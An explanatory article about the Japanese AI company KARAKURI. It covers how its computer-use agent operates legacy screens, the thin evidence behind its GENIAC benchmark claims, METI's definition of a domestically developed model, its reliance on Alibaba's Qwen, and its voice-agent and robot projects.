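KARAKURI's 2024 model, 8x7B Instruct, could use only the tools that a developer had connected to it. Many companies have old internal systems that are hard to connect to other software, but employees can operate them with a mouse and keyboard. A computer-use agent can operate these systems the same way, through the screen.

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop and asks it to send an order to an office instead of a home address. The agent might handle the request like this:

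1. The agent's software takes a picture of the shop's order system and gives it to the vision-language model, together with the customer's message and an instruction to change the address.
2. One part of the model divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The language part processes these alongside the text, which lets it match the order number in the message to the box labelled 注文番号 ("order number") on the screen.
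3. The model writes out an action, such as a click 412 pixels from the left and 180 from the top. An ordinary program moves the pointer there and clicks.
4. The software takes a new picture, and the model writes the next action. It enters the number, opens the order and chooses 変更 ("change") instead of the 取消 ("cancel") button beside it.
5. On the last page, the model compares the name and the new address with the customer's message. If they match, it presses 確定 ("confirm"). If they don't, a well-designed agent passes the case to a person.

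KARAKURI's recordings of computer use are useful for this kind of work because they can pair each screen with what a skilled employee did next. A model can learn from thousands of such pairs.

Small error rates compound over a long task. If a model gets each action right 98% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it completes a ten-action task without error only $0.98^{10} \approx 82\%$ of the time. A high score on questions about single pictures is therefore weak evidence that a model can reliably change an address.

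### The claims in NEDO's project summary

According to NEDO's summary of the second-cycle project, the model KARAKURI built from Qwen2.5 VL 32B scored among the best open models of its size or smaller, compared well with closed frontier models, and was the first Qwen vision-language model trained on Trainium. KARAKURI evidently wrote at least part of the summary, since the Japanese text refers to it as 当社, "our company". The summary's appearance on a government website is not evidence that NEDO checked the claims.

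Neither the summary nor the text of the model card from Karakuri (2025) names any benchmarks or gives any scores. The most important missing number is the score of the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has the same number of parameters as KARAKURI's version. If the Qwen model was already among the best open models of its size, KARAKURI's version could have a "top-level" score even if the extra training had achieved nothing. The first claim may well be true, but it doesn't show that KARAKURI improved the model.

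Both models are free to download, so anyone with enough computing power could test whether KARAKURI's model understands Japanese images better than the original. Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2025) describes a test suite called llm-jp-eval-mm, which has ten Japanese tasks and two English ones, and sample code for testing different models under the same conditions. It also describes MECHA-Ja, a set of 1,821 multiple-choice questions about 603 pictures of Japanese daily life. These tests could compare how well the two models understand Japanese images, but would not show whether KARAKURI's model clicks the right button.

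The comparison with closed models is even vaguer, because the summary doesn't name them. The claim is at least plausible for mid-2025. NABLAS, another Tokyo company in the same cycle, reported a score of 29.15 on JDocQA, a test of questions about Japanese documents with charts and tables. According to NEDO's summary of that project, this beat the November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. NABLAS also released code for reproducing its model. KARAKURI could have given the same details in its own summary. Closed models have improved greatly since then, so a good result in 2025 would be of little use to a buyer in late 2026.

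The Trainium claim has better support, at least in part. KARAKURI was already testing an earlier Qwen vision-language model on the chip in January 2025, and its model card specifies 20 Trainium servers. The claim to be first is harder to establish, because a company can train a model on rented chips without telling anyone. Being first would also be an achievement in software engineering more than in AI quality, since developers write most training software for NVIDIA's chips and getting a new kind of model to train on another chip can take a lot of work.

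That work would help other developers if KARAKURI shared it. According to the summary, KARAKURI will later release the code and know-how, the customer-support benchmark, and the results of a trial that had already started at a client company. The model card identifies neuronx-nemo-megatron as the Amazon software that KARAKURI started from, but another team would also need KARAKURI's changes to it.

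The benchmark matters more for judging the model because it is meant to test the job KARAKURI built the model to do. A company that writes its own test can easily favour its own product unintentionally, so outsiders would need to see the questions as well as the scores. If METI kept its planned conditions for the third cycle, KARAKURI also had to publish benchmark results for that project after March 2026.

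### What makes a model "domestic"

KARAKURI describes KARAKURI LM as *kokusan*, or domestically produced, although the models derive from foreign ones. METI's definition allows this. In its planning document for the third cycle, METI counts a model as developed in Japan if its developer is registered in Japan and has a development site there, regardless of where the base model comes from.

METI planned to support three kinds of project: training a model from scratch, continuing the pretraining of any existing model, and fine-tuning a model developed in Japan. Fine-tuning a foreign model did not qualify, so a company that started from Qwen would have to do some further pretraining. Featherless describes VL 2 8B as "fine-tuned" from Qwen3-VL, but people often use that word for any later training, so it doesn't show that KARAKURI skipped the further pretraining.

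Under this definition, a Chinese model seems to count as Japanese once a Japanese company has continued its pretraining. A second company could then get support for fine-tuning that model, even though Alibaba had done most of the training.

A client that runs the original Qwen models in-house gets the same data protection as with KARAKURI's versions. Where both carry the Apache licence, the client is also equally free to train the model further and use it commercially. KARAKURI adds Japanese and customer-support training, and gives clients a supplier in Tokyo to call when something goes wrong.

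A derived model also inherits behaviors from its base. ABEJA, another Japanese company in the second cycle, built its models on Qwen2.5 and found that they occasionally switched into Chinese. ABEJA expected further pretraining to fix this, but METI reported in January 2025 that the problem remained after a first round of training. ABEJA suspected either a technique used in the base model or stray Chinese in the artificial text that Alibaba had trained on. It could only guess at the second cause because it had not seen that text. Nothing in METI's account suggests that KARAKURI had the same problem, but KARAKURI also depends on training data it didn't choose.

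Other companies in the programme have dealt with this dependence differently. Preferred Networks trained its PLaMo model from scratch, without any foreign base model, which gives it far more control at a much higher cost. Nomura Research Institute planned to work with several open models to avoid relying on any one. KARAKURI has changed suppliers, using base models that trace back to Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Upstage in little more than two years.

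However, all three of its vision-language models are built on Alibaba's Qwen models. If Alibaba stopped releasing new ones, KARAKURI would have to look elsewhere for a better base and repeat its training. It could reuse its recordings of Japanese computer work with any new model, so the recordings may depend less on foreign companies than anything else it has made.

### Voice and robots in 2026

KARAKURI announced its voice agent two months after the third cycle ended. The timing fits the project's aim of adding speech, but in its October 2026 release the company does not name the model behind the agent or say that it was developed through GENIAC.

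KARAKURI's 52.7% resolution rate at Mitsui Direct covers only night-time enquiries. That may be a good result if callers would otherwise have had to wait until morning. Leaving slightly under half of enquiries unresolved would be much harder to accept during the day, when callers could have spoken to a person straight away. The daytime rate could also be quite different, because people may call about different things. To judge the agent properly, Mitsui Direct would need to count how many "resolved" callers rang again about the same problem.

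KARAKURI has also started a robot-control project with Upstage and JTEKT, a Japanese manufacturer of steering systems and machine tools. They are developing a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. The model resembles a computer-use agent, but it must send continuous commands to all of a robot's joints rather than choose one position on a screen to click. Highlanders' humanoid N, for example, can move in 31 independent ways. A robot also can't undo a mistake such as dropping something. In its release, KARAKURI says only that development has begun and gives no test results or completion date.
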